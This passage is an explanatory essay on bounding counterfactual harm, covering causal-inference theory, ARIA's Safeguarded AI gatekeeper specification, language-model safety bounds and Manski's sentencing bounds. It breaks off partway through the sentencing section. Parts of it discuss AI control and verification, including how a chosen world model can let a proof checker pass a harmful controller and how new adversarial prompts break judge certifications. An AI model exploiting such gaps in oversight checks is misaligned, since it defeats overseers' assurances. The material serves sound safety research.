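# Bounds Instead of Point Estimates for Claims About Counterfactual Harm

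## What a bound on counterfactual harm says and what can be checked

In causal inference, the branch of statistics that studies the effects of actions, a bound on counterfactual harm is an interval that must contain the probability of that harm if the data and the stated assumptions are right. A person suffers counterfactual harm when a bad outcome follows the action taken and would not have followed some baseline action, such as standard care or doing nothing. Medical statisticians study it to learn whether a drug that helps on average also hurts some patients. More recently, AI researchers have proposed that automated decision systems should estimate it and keep it low.

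If a patient takes a drug and dies, nobody can observe whether the same patient would have lived without it. An analyst can add enough assumptions to get a single number for the share of patients harmed, or can report an interval containing all values consistent with the data, which is often wide.

### Potential outcomes and causal models

A potential outcome is what would happen to a given person under a given action, whether or not anyone takes that action. Suppose a trial compares a new treatment with a baseline, and the outcome is recovery. Each participant has two potential outcomes: Y₁ under the treatment and Y₀ under the baseline, with 1 for recovery and 0 for no recovery. There are then four possible kinds of people: those who recover either way, those who recover neither way, those who recover only with the treatment and are saved by it, and those who recover only with the baseline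 and are harmed by the treatment. The trial reveals only one of Y₁ and Y₀ for each participant, so nobody can tell from the results which kind each participant is.

A structural causal model also specifies how the outcomes arise. It has an equation that determines each variable from its direct causes and unobserved background factors, and a probability distribution over those factors. To find the outcome under treatment, one replaces the equation for the action with the constant "treatment" and solves the remaining equations. Setting the action to the baseline instead, with the same background factors, gives the baseline outcome. Each background state therefore determines both Y₁ and Y₀, and the probability of harm is the total probability of the background states in which Y₀ = 1 and Y₁ = 0.

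A fully written-out structural causal model always yields a single number for harm, but a less detailed model may not. A causal Bayesian network, for example, has a table of probabilities in place of each equation. *Intervention and Conditioning in Causal Bayesian Networks* (Galhotra and Halpern, 2024) explains that such a network generally gives a range of probabilities for a statement that combines outcomes under different actions. The tables determine how often people recover under each action, but not whether the same people recover under each.

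### Two definitions of harm

*Counterfactual harm* (Richens, Beard and Thompson, 2022) gives a formula for the comparison. It uses a default action and a utility function U, which scores how good an outcome is for the person affected. The harm of an action with outcome y is the expected value of max{0, U(y\*) − U(y)}, where y\* is the outcome the default action would have produced. In the full version, utility can also depend on the action and the context. Taking the maximum with zero keeps cases where the action helped from cancelling cases where it hurt. When only survival matters, the expected harm is the probability that Y₀ = 1 and Y₁ = 0.

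The motivating example is a disease that kills half of untreated patients. Treatment 1 cures 60% of patients and does nothing for the other 40%, half of whom then die. Treatment 2 cures 80% and kills 20%. Both treatments have an 80% recovery rate. Compared with no treatment, Treatment 1 has a harm of 0 because it never kills anyone. Treatment 2 has a harm of 0.1 because half of the 20% it kills would have recovered untreated.

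Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022), in *A Causal Analysis of Harm*, define harm using a default utility instead of a default action. An action harms a person if the outcome gives them less than the default utility, and if taking that action rather than some alternative caused that outcome rather than a better one. They also recognize some causes without which the outcome would still have happened. Suppose a man dies of a heart attack a moment before a cannonball would have killed him. He would have died without the heart attack too, so simply comparing the outcomes shows no harm. Beckers and colleagues hold fixed the fact that the cannonball did not kill him, remove the heart attack, and find that he lives, so they count the heart attack as harmful.

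These choices change the numbers. In *Quantifying Harm* (2022), Beckers, Chockler and Halpern compare each of the same two treatments with the other as well as with no treatment. They calculate that Treatment 1 harms 16% of patients and Treatment 2 harms 20%. They also object to "no treatment" as the default, because a doctor who refuses to treat anybody would then harm nobody. This objection seems fair, but a different baseline action would answer it. With any baseline, a figure for harm means little unless the comparison is stated.

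Statistical work on bounds mostly uses the simple comparison of Y₁ with Y₀. In *Path-specific harm decomposition*, Yan, Frauen and colleagues (2026) call the resulting probability the fraction negatively affected, a standard name for the share of people a change makes worse off.

### One trial, two models

Suppose a coin flip assigns each of 2,000 people in a trial to the treatment or the baseline, and half of each group recovers. *What's the Harm?* (Kallus, 2022) opens with almost the same case, an online test in which each version of a page gets clicks from half the users who see it.

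Here are two structural causal models of the trial. Both have a single background factor B, which for each person is 0 or 1 with equal probability.

- In the no-effect model, Y = B under either action. People with B = 1 recover and people with B = 0 do not, whatever anyone gives them. The treatment harms nobody.
- In the swap model, Y = B under the treatment and Y = 1 − B under the baseline. People with B = 1 recover only if treated, and people with B = 0 recover only if untreated. The treatment saves half of the population and harms the other half.

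In both the no-effect model and the swap model, Y is a fair coin flip under the treatment and also under the baseline. If each person gets only one action, every possible record of the trial has the same probability under both models, so no such experiment can tell them apart, however large it is. This holds even if the experimenter changes the proportions assigned to each group or lets each assignment depend on earlier results.

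Even if each person receives both actions in turn, the experimenter can treat the two results as Y₀ and Y₁ only by assuming that the first action did not affect the second result. A patient who has already recovered under the baseline, for example, no longer has the condition that the treatment was meant to treat.

The argument uses a general lemma from Shpitser and Pearl (2012), *What Counterfactuals Can Be Tested*. If even one pair of admissible models predicts the same results for every possible experiment but gives different values for some quantity, then nobody can compute that quantity from experiments alone.

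### From the two models to an interval

The two models are extremes, and simple arithmetic gives the cases between them. Let h be the share of people whom the treatment harms. Half of the population recovers under each action, so h determines the other three shares.

| | Recovers with treatment | Does not recover with treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Recovers with baseline | 0.5 − h | h |
| Does not recover with baseline | h | 0.5 − h |

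No share can be negative, so h lies between 0 and 0.5. Every value in that range gives a valid table that matches the trial. The no-effect model has h = 0 and the swap model has h = 0.5.

The identified set of a quantity is the set of all values it takes in models consistent with the data and the assumptions. In this table, the identified set for h is the interval from 0 to 0.5. A quantity is point identified if its identified set is a single number. *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined* (Manski 2026) defines a quantity as partially identified if its identified set is smaller than the logical range but larger than a point. Harm in the trial is partially identified, because a probability can be anything from 0 to 1 and the trial rules out values above 0.5.

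Bounds are sharp when they are the narrowest valid ones, which means that an admissible model reaches each end or comes arbitrarily close to it. The bounds 0 and 0.5 are sharp because the no-effect and swap models reach them. Width is the upper bound minus the lower, here 0.5. An interval from 0 to 0.6 would be an outer approximation, which is wider than necessary but safe to use as a guarantee because it contains the whole identified set. An interval from 0.1 to 0.4 would be an inner approximation, which leaves out part of the identified set, so the true value could lie outside it.

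The same calculation can be applied to the two treatments described by Richens and colleagues. Each has an 80% recovery rate, against 50% without treatment. The people harmed must be among the 20% who die when treated, and the rates are consistent with all or none of them being people who would have recovered untreated. Harm therefore lies between 0 and 0.2 for both treatments. The harm figures of 0 and 0.1 come from the description of how each treatment works, which survival rates from a trial would not supply. Richens and colleagues acknowledge that their method assumes a known causal model, and suggest using upper bounds on harm where no such model is available.

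The average effect of the treatment, by contrast, is point identified. It equals the share saved minus the share harmed, which is h − h = 0 whatever h is. Some statisticians would consider only this average. Sawant and Stensrud (2025), in *Counterfactual Harm*, favour "interventionist harm", which exists only when the treatment lowers average utility. A trial can show whether it does without any assumption about how a person's outcomes with and without treatment are related.

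They also argue that the counterfactual definition can rank treatments in a circle. In their invented tuberculosis example, strong antibiotics work better than no treatment for between 1/2 and 2/3 of patients, weak antibiotics work better than strong ones for between 1/2 and 2/3, and no treatment works better than weak antibiotics for between 2/3 and 5/6. All three options have the same average utility.

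But the circle arises only if the baseline changes. If harm is always measured against no treatment, it is at most 1/2 for strong antibiotics and at least 2/3 for weak ones, so strong antibiotics do less harm. The example is therefore a strong objection to using this criterion to switch treatments step by step, but a much weaker one to bounding harm relative to a fixed baseline. The deeper disagreement is over whether the difference between the no-effect model and the swap model matters. Kallus thinks it does, and that a change with zero average effect is not necessarily harmless.

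### Why a larger trial does not help

With 1,000 people in each group, the usual 95% confidence interval for a recovery rate near one half extends about three percentage points either side. With 100,000 in each group, it extends about 0.3 points. This sampling error shrinks toward zero as the trial grows. The interval for h does not shrink, because only one of each new participant's two outcomes is observed. A larger trial only estimates the ends of that interval, 0 and 0.5, more precisely.

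Manski credits the economist Tjalling Koopmans with formalising this separation in 1949. Koopmans supposed that the analyst already knows the exact probability distribution of the observations, as if from infinitely many of them. Anything that remains unknown is then an identification problem. A careful study reports both kinds of uncertainty, and Kallus does so by deriving the bounds first and then putting confidence intervals around their estimated ends.

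Measuring a relevant characteristic of each participant can narrow the bounds even when adding participants would not. Suppose a blood test, taken before the trial starts, comes back positive for half of the participants. Among the positives, 90% recover under either action, and among the negatives, 10% do, so the overall recovery rate is still one half under each action. But at most 10% of the positives can be harmed, because only 10% fail to recover when treated, and at most 10% of the negatives can be harmed, because only 10% recover with the baseline. The upper bound therefore falls from 0.5 to 0.1. Kallus proves that conditioning on such measured characteristics gives sharp bounds, and that the interval shrinks to a point only if, in practically every group, the outcome is certain under at least one of the two actions.

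Assumptions can also narrow the interval. The most important here are cross-world assumptions, which concern how one person's outcomes under different actions are related. Monotonicity is the assumption that the treatment never harms anyone. Independence is the assumption that a person's outcome under one action carries no information about their outcome under the other, so the probability of harm in the trial is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25.

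| Added to the recovery rates | Share harmed | Width |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 to 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Blood test | 0 to 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Independence, no blood test | 0.25 | 0 |
| Independence within each blood-test group | 0.09 | 0 |
| Monotonicity | 0 | 0 |

Adding the blood test changes the independence estimate from 0.25 to 0.09. The earlier estimate lies outside the range that is possible given the blood test. The new assumption-free interval, by contrast, lies within the earlier one. Galhotra and Halpern make this type of independence assumption to get unique answers, but they warn against it when an unobserved factor influences the outcome under several settings of its causes. In medicine, a patient's general health would usually be such a factor.

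A different weakness of monotonicity in this setting is that it assumes the conclusion that nobody was harmed. More generally, stronger assumptions make an inference less credible, a trade-off Manski calls the Law of Decreasing Credibility.

### The logical form of the claim

Written out, a bound on counterfactual harm has this form:

For every model M in the class 𝓜 that is consistent with the data D, the probability of harm in M lies in [l, u].

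The class 𝓜 contains all the causal models that satisfy the stated assumptions. For the trial, it contains every model in which a coin flip determines the action, and the action and some background factors determine recovery. D is the pair of recovery rates, l is 0 and u is 0.5. With real data the rates are estimates, so the statement also includes a confidence level. The bounds give no reason to favor any value in the interval, including the midpoint.

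Zhang, Tian and Bareinboim (2021), in *Partial Identification of Counterfactual Distributions*, set up the problem this way for causal models in general. They define l and u as the smallest and largest values of the quantity over all models that share a given causal diagram and reproduce the data. They prove that the interval is sound, meaning every such model gives a value inside it, and tight, meaning some model reaches each end.

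Soundness is harder to believe at first because 𝓜 contains infinitely many models, whose background could be a gene, or a thousand genes and the weather. In the trial, though, a background state matters only through which of the four kinds of person it produces, so a search over their four shares covers every model in the class. Similarly, Zhang and colleagues prove that for any causal diagram whose observed variables take finitely many values, a finite number of background states is enough to reproduce every counterfactual probability. The search then becomes an optimisation problem, which may take exponentially long to solve in the worst case. An analyst who tries some models and stops early has only an inner approximation, since an untried model might give a value outside it.

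### What an outside checker can confirm

Anyone with access to the trial's records can check the data by recounting the recoveries, looking at how the coin flips were logged, and seeing whether participants dropped out before anyone recorded their outcome.

They can also check the derivation. For the trial, they can confirm in a minute that the four shares add up to one, match the rates, and can't be negative. They can confirm sharpness just as easily by working out the recovery rates in the no-effect and swap models. In larger problems, the calculation may be a linear program, which can come with a certificate that lets simple software check the answer.

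Some assumptions have testable consequences. Monotonicity, the assumption that the treatment never harms anyone, implies that the recovery rate under the treatment is at least as high as the baseline's in every subgroup. A subgroup with 40% recovery under the treatment and 50% under the baseline would refute monotonicity (sampling error aside) and show that the treatment harmed at least 10% of that subgroup. The blood test refuted independence across the whole trial in much the same way. Passing such a test proves little, however. The original trial passes the test for monotonicity, but so would data from the swap model, in which the treatment harms half of the population.

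Nobody can confirm that the true model belongs to 𝓜. Recent work formally separates measurable quantities from unmeasurable ones. *Generalizing Causal Decision-Making* (2026) calls a counterfactual distribution realizable if physical operations can produce samples from it, including the dependence between outcomes of the same individual. *Optimal Experiments for Partial Causal Effect Identification* (2026) applies a test for realizability to a list of candidate experiments. According to this test, no trial can measure the probability of harm, which is the joint probability of recovering without the treatment and not recovering with it, although an analyst can assume it. *What is a good matching of probability measures?* (2025) concludes that evaluating such statements depends on conviction and choice.

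How much this matters depends on how small 𝓜 is. The interval from 0 to 0.5 comes from a very broad class. Its models must satisfy three conditions: actions are assigned at random, each recorded outcome is the outcome of the action assigned, and one person's treatment does not affect another's recovery. The experimenter can ensure random assignment by design. Whether the last condition holds is a matter of judgement. It would probably fail for an infectious disease, because treating one person affects whether their neighbours catch it.

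If the analyst adds monotonicity, the interval shrinks to the single value zero, which means that the system harmed nobody. This is the claim a developer would most like to make. A checker could still verify the records and the arithmetic, but the trial cannot confirm the monotonicity assumption on which the claim rests. Some proposals for guaranteed safe AI use credal sets, which are sets of probability distributions, in the role of 𝓜. They raise the same question of who should choose the class, which is partly a matter of governance.

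## A proposed AI safety specification: harm compared with doing nothing

Before developers can guarantee that an AI system will harm nobody who would otherwise have been safe, they have to state that claim precisely. *Safeguarded AI* (Dalrymple, 2024) does this. It is the founding thesis of a research programme at the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a public body that funds high-risk research.

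Testers can try only a finite set of prompts on an AI model, and if they find no problem, they still know little about the prompts they did not try. Dalrymple's thesis proposed a "gatekeeper" instead. AI models would help scientists write a world model, which is a mathematical description of how an AI system's outputs affect its surroundings, and a specification of what counts as safe. Other AI models would search for a proof that a new controller meets the specification, and a simple, trusted program would check the proof before anybody deployed the controller. Suggested uses included balancing electricity grids and controlling medical devices.

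### The formula

One example specification in the thesis puts an upper limit on counterfactual harm:

E_{ω∼Ω} ( ∃v:V Harmed(v)(WorldModel(S ↦ AIController)(ω)) ∧ ¬Harmed(v)(WorldModel(S ↦ DoNothing)(ω)) ) < 10⁻⁴

The formula means that there must be less than a one in 10,000 chance that somebody comes to harm under the AI controller who would have been unharmed if the controller had done nothing. The thesis does not define V or S next to the formula, so the table uses the natural reading of each.

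| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| ω | One background state, covering everything the controller does not determine, such as the weather, equipment faults and people's health |
| Ω | All the possible background states, with a probability distribution over them |
| E | The average over background states. If a true statement counts as 1 and a false one as 0, the average is the probability that the statement is true |
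| ∃v:V | There is at least one person v in the group V |
| Harmed(v) | Person v comes to harm in a given course of events |
| WorldModel(S ↦ AIController)(ω) | The course of events when the AI controller fills the slot S in the world model and the background state is ω |
| WorldModel(S ↦ DoNothing)(ω) | The course of events from the same ω when a controller that takes no action fills the slot |
| ∧, ¬ | "And", "not" |

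Most importantly, the same ω appears twice. Suppose ω includes a storm that brings down a certain power line at six in the evening. The storm hits that line in both courses of events, which differ only in what the controller does. One background state gives an outcome for each possible controller, so the world model is a structural causal model. If the formula used a fresh ω for each course of events, it could compare a person on a stormy evening with the same person on a calm one. The two outcomes would then be independent, and the result would not show whether the AI made the difference.

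Dalrymple also wanted world models to allow for Knightian uncertainty, in which some unknowns have no single assigned probability. The average in the formula then becomes a range.

A controller that does nothing passes this specification perfectly, because its outcomes are the same as those of doing nothing, and nobody can be both harmed and unharmed in the same course of events. The specification is therefore useful only alongside a performance specification, and the thesis also calls for specifications of task success.

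The formula also uses the simple comparison of outcomes, so it would miss a case like the heart attack that came just before the cannonball. *Safeguarded AI* (Dalrymple, 2024), a later version of the thesis, refers readers to work by Halpern and colleagues on quantifying harm, which does count such cases.

### Bounds for one person

Suppose V contains a single person. Let p₁ be the probability that this person is harmed under the AI, and p₀ the probability that they are harmed if it does nothing. With enough data, an analyst could estimate both, for example by switching the AI on and off at random in many similar situations. Let h be the probability in the formula, which is the probability that the person is harmed under the AI but would not be harmed if it did nothing. Together, p₁, p₀ and h determine the probability of each combination of outcomes.

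| | Harm if the AI does nothing | No harm if the AI does nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Harm under the AI | p₁ − h | h |
| No harm under the AI | p₀ − p₁ + h | 1 − p₀ − h |

No probability can be negative. The top row requires h to be at most p₁ and at least 0. The bottom row requires h to be at least p₁ − p₀ and at most 1 − p₀. Together these conditions give

max(0, p₁ − p₀) ≤ h ≤ min(p₁, 1 − p₀).

When both risks are one half, the interval runs from 0 to 0.5, as it did for the trial in which half of each group recovered.

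Two simple world models show that the bounds are sharp. In both, the background state is a number u drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, and the person comes to harm under the AI when u is below p₁.

- In the overlap model, the person comes to harm under inaction when u is below p₀. The same background states are dangerous either way, as far as possible, and h equals the lower bound.
- In the separation model, the person comes to harm under inaction when u is above 1 − p₀. The dangerous background states differ as far as possible, and h equals the upper bound.

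### Three cases against the threshold

The limit of 10⁻⁴ is 0.0001. Three invented pairs of risks show what a checker could conclude if they knew p₁ and p₀ exactly.

| Risk under the AI, p₁ | Risk under inaction, p₀ | Bounds on h | Is h below 0.0001? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.00005 | Any value | Upper bound at most 0.00005 | Yes |
| 0.010 | 0.012 | 0 to 0.010 | Undecided |
| 0.010 | 0.008 | 0.002 to 0.010 | No |

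With p₁ = 0.00005, the AI passes regardless of what would have happened without it, because everyone it counterfactually harms is among those who come to harm under it. The checker therefore does not need to know p₀.

With p₁ = 0.010 and p₀ = 0.008, the AI fails the specification. Among 10,000 people with these risks, about 100 come to harm if the AI acts and about 80 if it does nothing. At least 20 of the 100 would therefore have been safe if it had done nothing, which is 20 times the limit.

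A difficult case is p₁ = 0.010 and p₀ = 0.012, where the AI lowers the total risk. Out of 10,000 people, 100 come to harm instead of 120. Perhaps all 100 would have come to harm anyway, and the AI saved 20 others. Or perhaps the AI saved all 120 and injured 100 people who had been in no danger. Both possibilities are consistent with the same p₁ and p₀, so more data on these two risks would not show which is true. The upper bound is 100 times the limit.

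Given only the two risks, a checker can certify the claim if either p₁, the probability of harm under the AI, or 1 − p₀, the probability of safety under inaction, is below 0.0001. The checker can refute the claim if p₁ exceeds p₀ by at least 0.0001. Otherwise, the claim stays open.

This result is disappointing for the specification, which compares the AI with inaction to avoid blaming it for harm that would have happened anyway. A checker who knows only the two risks can rarely discount that harm. Unless harm under inaction is almost certain, the counterfactual limit is as hard to certify as a flat limit on all harm under the AI.

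The specification has the opposite problem when harm under inaction is almost certain. Suppose an AI controls a ventilator, and the patient would die with probability 0.99995 if the machine did nothing. Then h is at most 0.00005 even if the AI kills every patient. The obvious remedy is to compare the AI with the controller hospitals already use instead of with doing nothing. Dalrymple asks for early applications to have an existing predictor or controller for comparison, so a better baseline should usually be available.

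### What the world model adds

The formula gives a single number for h, not an interval, because it contains one complete world model. That number depends on the choice of model, which the data may not support. In the undecided case, the AI passes under the overlap model, where h is 0, but fails badly under the separation model, where h is 0.010. As with the no-effect and swap models, no trial can tell the two apart. If a developer submitted the overlap model with a valid proof, the proof checker would be right to accept it, because it only checks that the conclusion follows from the model.

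Dalrymple relies on teams to audit the world models, and calls for a modelling language that they can read. An auditor could examine the reasons for expecting the dangerous background states to overlap. In a power grid, for example, engineers know a lot about which faults cause a blackout with and without a given safety device, so an auditor can judge the overlap model against known physics. Auditors would have much less evidence for judging an overlap model of patients or road users.

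A more cautious specification would require the limit to hold in every world model that fits the data and the stated assumptions. The typical safety property in the thesis already follows this pattern, requiring that the probability of an event lie between l(θ) and u(θ) for every value of a parameter θ in a set Θ. For harm, this would mean certifying the upper bound on h instead of its value in one chosen model.

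The upper bound falls if the controller's sensors can tell dangerous situations from safe ones. Suppose a warning light comes on in 1.2% of situations. When it is on, somebody is certain to be harmed if the AI does nothing, and the AI prevents one in six of these harms. When it is off, nobody is harmed either way. The overall risks are still 0.012 if the AI does nothing and 0.010 if it acts, but h must now be 0, because everyone the AI fails to protect would have been harmed anyway. If the AI causes no harm while the light is off, a checker can certify the claim only if fewer than about 0.8% of the warnings are false alarms, meaning that inaction would have been safe.

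Records of what happens when people decide for themselves whether to use a system can sometimes narrow the interval further.

Unpredictable surroundings can increase h. If a traffic controller delays one car by two seconds, the delay may change which cars meet at a junction an hour later, and so which drivers crash. A person's two outcomes could then be close to independent, which would make h about p₁(1 − p₀). In the undecided case that is about 0.00988, almost the upper bound, although the AI has made the roads safer on average. Dalrymple wants application areas that are not too sensitive to initial conditions, mainly so that prediction is possible. A counterfactual specification is another reason for this restriction, because in a very sensitive system almost any action harms some people who would otherwise have been safe.

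### From one person to "someone"

The formula sets a limit of one in 10,000 on the chance that even one person suffers counterfactual harm. When the system affects many people, this is far stricter than applying the same limit to each person's risk.

The simplest way to cover a group is to add up the individual bounds, because the probability that at least one of several events happens is never more than the sum of their probabilities. If a controller affects a million people, the sum of their upper bounds must be below 10⁻⁴, so the bounds must average less than 10⁻¹⁰, or one in ten billion. The individual bound of 0.00005 that passed easily above would be useless here, because a million such bounds add up to 50.

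Adding people's probabilities of harm is exact when no background state harms two people at once, and nearly exact when harms to different people are independent and equally likely. In the independent case, each person's probability could exceed 10⁻¹⁰ by only about 0.005%. The sum greatly overstates the risk that someone is harmed only when harms come in clusters. If the sole danger is a blackout that would harm all million people together, the probability that someone is harmed equals the probability of the blackout, and each person's risk can be almost 10⁻⁴.

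A checker who knows about such clusters can avoid adding up individual bounds by bounding the probability for the whole group directly. Let P₁ be the probability that anyone in the group comes to harm under the AI. Anyone the AI counterfactually harms also comes to harm under the AI, so the probability in the formula is at most P₁. If engineers can show that P₁ is below 10⁻⁴, they don't need individual bounds. This works for a system with a few rare, well-understood failures, but hardly for a service with a million users, some of whom will come to harm for unrelated reasons.

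Showing that the specification fails is much easier, because one person is enough. It fails if the AI raises anyone's risk by 0.0001 or more, even if it halves everyone else's risk.

The formula also doesn't specify the period of time the limit covers. If the limit applies to each day separately, the probability that someone suffers counterfactual harm over a year could approach 365 × 10⁻⁴, or 3.65%. A regulator comparing two certificates would need to know the period and the number of people each one covers.

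### Work that bounds the factual risk alone

Since h cannot exceed p₁, one way to meet the specification is to ignore the counterfactual and bound the risk under the AI directly. Recent work on language models offers several ways to bound such factual risks.

*Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues, 2026) studies the probability that a model gives a harmful answer to one fixed prompt. A classifier, a list of forbidden words or a human moderator decides which answers are harmful. The paper uses the Clopper–Pearson interval, a standard method from 1934, to put an upper bound on this probability. If n independent answers are all harmless, the upper bound at 95% confidence is 1 − 0.025^(1/n). It therefore takes about 36,900 harmless answers in a row to get the bound below 10⁻⁴, and about 37 billion to get it below 10⁻¹⁰.

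Sampling also gives a lower bound, but it is zero until a harmful answer is sampled. Nazeri and colleagues' main contribution is a better lower bound for rare harms. A language model writes an answer one token, or word fragment, at a time, and gives each possible next token a probability. All possible answers therefore form a tree, and the probability of a branch is the product of the probabilities along it. The tree is too large to search completely, so the algorithm explores the parts that look most dangerous, guided by a direction in the model's internal activations that separates harmful answers from harmless ones. When it reaches a branch that is already harmful, it adds that branch's probability to a running total.

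Any continuation of a harmful answer also counts as harmful, so the total can never exceed the true probability. If the guidance is poor, the lower bound is small but still valid. Unlike the sampling bounds, it has no confidence level, because the algorithm reads the probabilities from the model instead of estimating them.

In one experiment, Nazeri and colleagues asked Llama 3.2 3B Instruct, a small open model, for the ingredients of an explosive, and labelled an answer harmful if it named any of three chemicals. They limited each method to 1,000 tokens, which at one typical setting allowed only about 70 sampled answers. None of those answers was harmful, which gave an upper bound of 0.049 on the probability of a harmful answer. The tree search gave a lower bound of about 6 × 10⁻⁷. The probability could be anywhere from roughly one in 1.7 million to one in 20, and a limit of 10⁻⁴ falls inside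 that range. Unlike the interval for h, this range would shrink with more computation.

Sampling sometimes works better than the tree search. When the larger model, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, was asked for ways to rob a bank, harmful answers were common enough at one setting that sampling gave a lower bound of 0.024, while the tree search gave one of about 4 × 10⁻⁹.

Only the upper bounds also apply to counterfactual harm. If a model can hurt people only through harmful answers, then the probability of a harmful answer is at least p₁, which is at least h, so an upper bound on that probability is also an upper bound on h. A lower bound on the probability of a harmful answer does not give a lower bound on h, because most harmful answers may hurt nobody, and a user who gets a dangerous recipe from the model might have found the same recipe in a library. The labels are also crude. In the explosives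 test, an answer that names a chemical only to warn against it counts as harmful. Nazeri and colleagues conclude from the harmful answers they found that the model cannot be certified as safe. That is fair if the claim is that the model never produces such answers, but it does not settle the claim about counterfactual harm.

Upper bounds for many prompts at once need a further assumption. *Tight PAC-Bayes Generalisation Guarantees for Large Language Model Judges* (2026) bounds the expected loss of a judge, a model trained to assess the safety of another model's responses. The guarantee covers all judges in a stated class simultaneously, so a developer may pick one after seeing the certification sample. But that sample must come from the same distribution as the prompts and responses in deployment, and the model under supervision, its system prompt and its decoding procedure must stay fixed.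 The sample may include adversarial prompts, but a new kind of adversarial prompt invented after certification would break the assumption.

If an AI's factual risk is too high, it can decline to act in some cases. *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?* (2026) proves that a predictor with average risk μ must abstain in at least a fraction (μ − α)/(1 − α) of all cases to keep its risk at or below α in the cases it does answer. For a risk of 0.010 and a limit of 0.0001, that is 0.99%. Abstaining suits the counterfactual specification when it amounts to doing nothing, because a person's two outcomes are then identical and the case adds no counterfactual harm. The AI in the undecided case could therefore pass without any cross-world assumption. However, only an AI that ranked cases perfectly by risk could abstain in as few as 0.99% of them. Any other AI would have to abstain more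 often, and each time it would give up the chance to prevent harm.

### What became of the proposal

In the later 2024 version of the thesis, Dalrymple had already relaxed what would count as a guarantee to include, besides proven bounds, some estimates that are certain to be correct only in the limit, provided they include adversarial training. Such an estimate can be below the true risk when someone uses it, so it lacks the safety of an outer approximation.

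In November 2025, ARIA cancelled the selection of a team to develop specialised AI for the gatekeeper workflow, which it had been about to make. In an interview, ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple said that every leading model of the previous year had been more capable than expected. Dalrymple now expected general-purpose models to have many of the necessary abilities soon anyway. ARIA decided instead to widen the programme's mathematical toolkit from the control of physical systems to areas such as software and hardware verification.

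ARIA then dropped a planned call for applications in cyber-physical systems (systems in which software controls physical processes). On its *Safeguarded AI* page, ARIA wrote that the programme had hoped to show a much safer way to deploy AI than a general-purpose chat service. It added that rapid progress had since disproved the hypothesis that high-risk AI might not become openly available.

Nora Ammann, who succeeded Dalrymple as programme director, published a new thesis in May 2026. It moves £18 million from training specialised models to tooling and makes cybersecurity the initial focus for applications. It still includes the counterfactual specification as an example. In *Safeguarded AI*, Ammann describes the specification in words, as a limit on the likelihood of harm compared with what would have happened if the system had done nothing.

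ARIA is now spending £22 million on eight projects to test whether AI can help prove that production-grade software and hardware are secure. On its funding page, ARIA asks applicants for components whose key security properties have machine-checked proofs under clearly stated threat models and assumptions. Many such properties concern only what a program does, for example that it never reads another program's memory, so proving them doesn't require knowing what would have happened if the program had done nothing.

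The harder question will come up again if the programme reaches the areas that Ammann lists for later, including energy, transport and medical devices. Some of the theory work is already moving in that direction. ARIA's *Funded projects* page lists an active project on the formal certification of AI agents in the world, led by Alessandro Abate of Oxford, one of Nazeri's co-authors.

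## Juvenile sentencing and gun laws: bounds when nobody ran an experiment

A randomised trial can identify the average effect of a treatment because chance decides who gets it. Judges and legislatures do not choose sentences and gun laws at random. A judge may confine the young offenders who seem most dangerous, and they might have reoffended more than the others whatever their sentence. Comparing them with the offenders the judge released mixes the effect of confinement with the differences that led the judge to confine them.

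Since 1990 the economist Charles Manski has studied what researchers can learn from such records. His method starts with an interval that needs no assumption about how anyone made the choice. The researcher then adds assumptions one at a time and reports the new interval after each. *Bounding Disagreements About Treatment Effects* (Manski and Nagin, 1998) applied the method to juvenile sentencing in Utah.

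### Filling in the missing outcomes

The Utah records cover 13,197 young offenders. Judges sent 11% of them to residential treatment, called confinement here, and released the rest, with or without a non-residential programme. Tabarrok (2008) reports in *Manski Bounds* that 77% of the confined group and 59% of the released group reoffended within two years. If judges had sentenced at random, this 18-percentage-point difference would estimate the effect of confinement on reoffending.

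Let Y₁ be 1 if a young person would reoffend after confinement, and Y₀ be 1 if they would reoffend after release. (Here 1 is the bad outcome.) The average effect is the reoffending rate if judges confined everybody, minus the rate if they released everybody. Each of these rates has an observed part and a missing part:

Pr(Y₁ = 1) = 0.11 × Pr(Y₁ = 1 | confined) + 0.89 × Pr(Y₁ = 1 | released)

Pr(Y₀ = 1) = 0.89 × Pr(Y₀ = 1 | released) + 0.11 × Pr(Y₀ = 1 | confined)

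The records give the first term on each line. They don't show how the released group would have behaved after confinement, or how the confined group would have behaved after release. But those two unknown rates are probabilities, so each lies between 0 and 1.

| | Observed part | Missing part | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judges confine everybody | 0.11 × 0.77 = 0.085 | 0 to 0.89 | 0.085 to 0.975 |
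| Judges release everybody | 0.89 × 0.59 = 0.525 | 0 to 0.11 | 0.525 to 0.635 |

The effect is lowest if confinement would have stopped all reoffending in the released group and everyone in the confined group would have reoffended if released. The lower bound is therefore 0.085 − 0.635 = −0.55. The opposite extremes give an upper bound of 0.975 − 0.525 = 0.45. Manski and Nagin's published interval, −0.56 to 0.44, differs slightly because the rates above are rounded. Both bounds are sharp because the records are consistent with either extreme.

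The width is 1 in any problem of this kind. Suppose judges confine a share p of offenders, and the reoffending rates are a in the confined group and b in the released group. Then the bounds are

lower = pa − (1 − p)b − p

upper = pa − (1 − p)b + (1 − p)

and subtracting one from the other leaves exactly 1. The interval also always contains zero. The lower bound can be rewritten as −[p(1 − a) + (1 − p)b], which is never positive, and the upper bound as pa + (1 − p)(1 − b), which is never negative. Without any data, the effect could be anywhere from −1 to 1, so the records halve the range but can never settle whether confinement increases or reduces reoffending.

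Measuring more about each person doesn't help here, although the blood test in the earlier trial did narrow the bounds on harm. Manski and Nagin split the offenders by how often police or others had previously referred them to the juvenile justice system, and each group's interval still had width 1.

The same records also bound counterfactual harm, meaning the share of people who would reoffend if confined but not if released. Anyone harmed in this sense must be among either those who were confined and reoffended (8.5% of the total) or those who were released and did not reoffend (36.5%). The share is therefore between 0% and 45%.

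### Assumptions about judges

Manski and Nagin considered two models of how judges choose sentences. In one, the outcome optimization model, judges pick the sentence that makes reoffending least likely. If so, confinement did not raise the reoffending rate of the offenders they confined, and would not have lowered the rate of those they released.

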